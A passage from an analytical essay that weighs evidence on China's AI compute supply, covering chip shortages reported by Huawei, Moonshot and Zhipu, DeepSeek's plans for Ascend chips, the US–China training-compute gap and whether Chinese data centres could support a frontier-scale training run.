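DeepSeek's plans support this. According to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, it wants 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for its new data centre and intends to use them for inference, with no current plans to train on them. These chips would be equivalent to 80,000 H100s, about as much compute as Horinger has. At the speed Cunningham estimates for 950DTs, they could do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as inference, so the decision suggests DeepSeek has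 better chips for training or doesn't yet trust Huawei's, though it may just need these chips more for its customers.

### What Chinese companies say about shortages

In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company was not expanding sales abroad because it could not meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. His statement is strong evidence of a shortage, because Huawei would normally want customers and Beijing to believe that it can replace Nvidia, although a reputation for scarcity does help it charge higher prices.

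Companies' actions are better evidence of a compute shortage than their complaints, because turning customers away costs them money. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, saying it wanted to keep its compute for existing members, according to Tom's Hardware. It had similar trouble a year earlier, when it admitted that Kimi K2 was very slow, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models* reported. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

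The biggest companies want more chips too. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the American government for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, but this request was nearly as large as everything Chinese companies were renting abroad.

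Liang's remarks may be the most candid, because he thought he was speaking privately. Although he had a reason to reassure investors, he said 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to only about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

Almost all of this evidence is about serving customers or releasing models on schedule, so it is less useful for judging whether a company could do one large training run.

### Do strong models prove that compute is abundant?

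Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with modest training runs, so the quality of their models is weak evidence of how many chips they have. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best American models by three to six months on reasoning tests. V4's pre-training took less than half the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier, and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on.

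A short lag is also consistent with a large compute gap. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly 15-fold a year. A developer that always had a sixteenth of the leader's training compute, and equally good methods, would therefore be about a year behind.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, which calculates that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China and that this alone would give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute measures a lead of only 6.5 months and attributes most of the difference to distillation of American models. Several Chinese developers deny distilling on a large scale, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the institute is right, about half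 of the expected lead has disappeared for reasons unrelated to China's chips.

The 16-fold figure is higher than the 4- to 11-fold ratios for the two countries' total compute. It covers only training, and the leading American developers may devote a larger share of their chips to training.

Recent signs suggest the lag is growing. Tom's Hardware puts it at up to nine months, and attributes this to tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. The rental rule is only a few weeks old, though, so it can't explain much of the lag yet. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was well below the latest American models in cybersecurity, the ability that made Mythos a concern.

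### Enough for what?

Whether the chips in China could handle a single frontier training run depends on how much compute Mythos took. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, a Chinese developer with Ulanqab to itself could have done the run in one to two months, even at the low utilisation estimated for LongCat. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ would take three to five months. Nobody has publicly shown that Chinese chips can handle a run of either size, but a developer with smuggled or rented Blackwells wouldn't need Chinese chips. If Mythos took 1.3 × 10²⁷, Ulanqab would need one to two years. One of the larger sites in Johor could do it in about seven months, if one developer controlled the whole site and the American government allowed it.

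China's position is weaker if "enough" means enough for a competitive developer, which also needs chips for research and for serving customers. These raise the requirement for a 10²⁶ FLOP model to roughly 50,000 to 170,000 H100s all year. ByteDance and Alibaba may have that many, counting the chips they rent. The startups probably don't, judging by Liang's 16,000 Huawei chips and Moonshot's closed subscriptions. Corvino's estimate of 128,000 H100e for all training in China is probably too low, but it suggests that each developer may have few chips for training. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each using more than a million H100e at the end of 2025.

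By any count, the United States had at least four times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. Colossus 2, in the United States, has nine times the compute of Ulanqab, in China.
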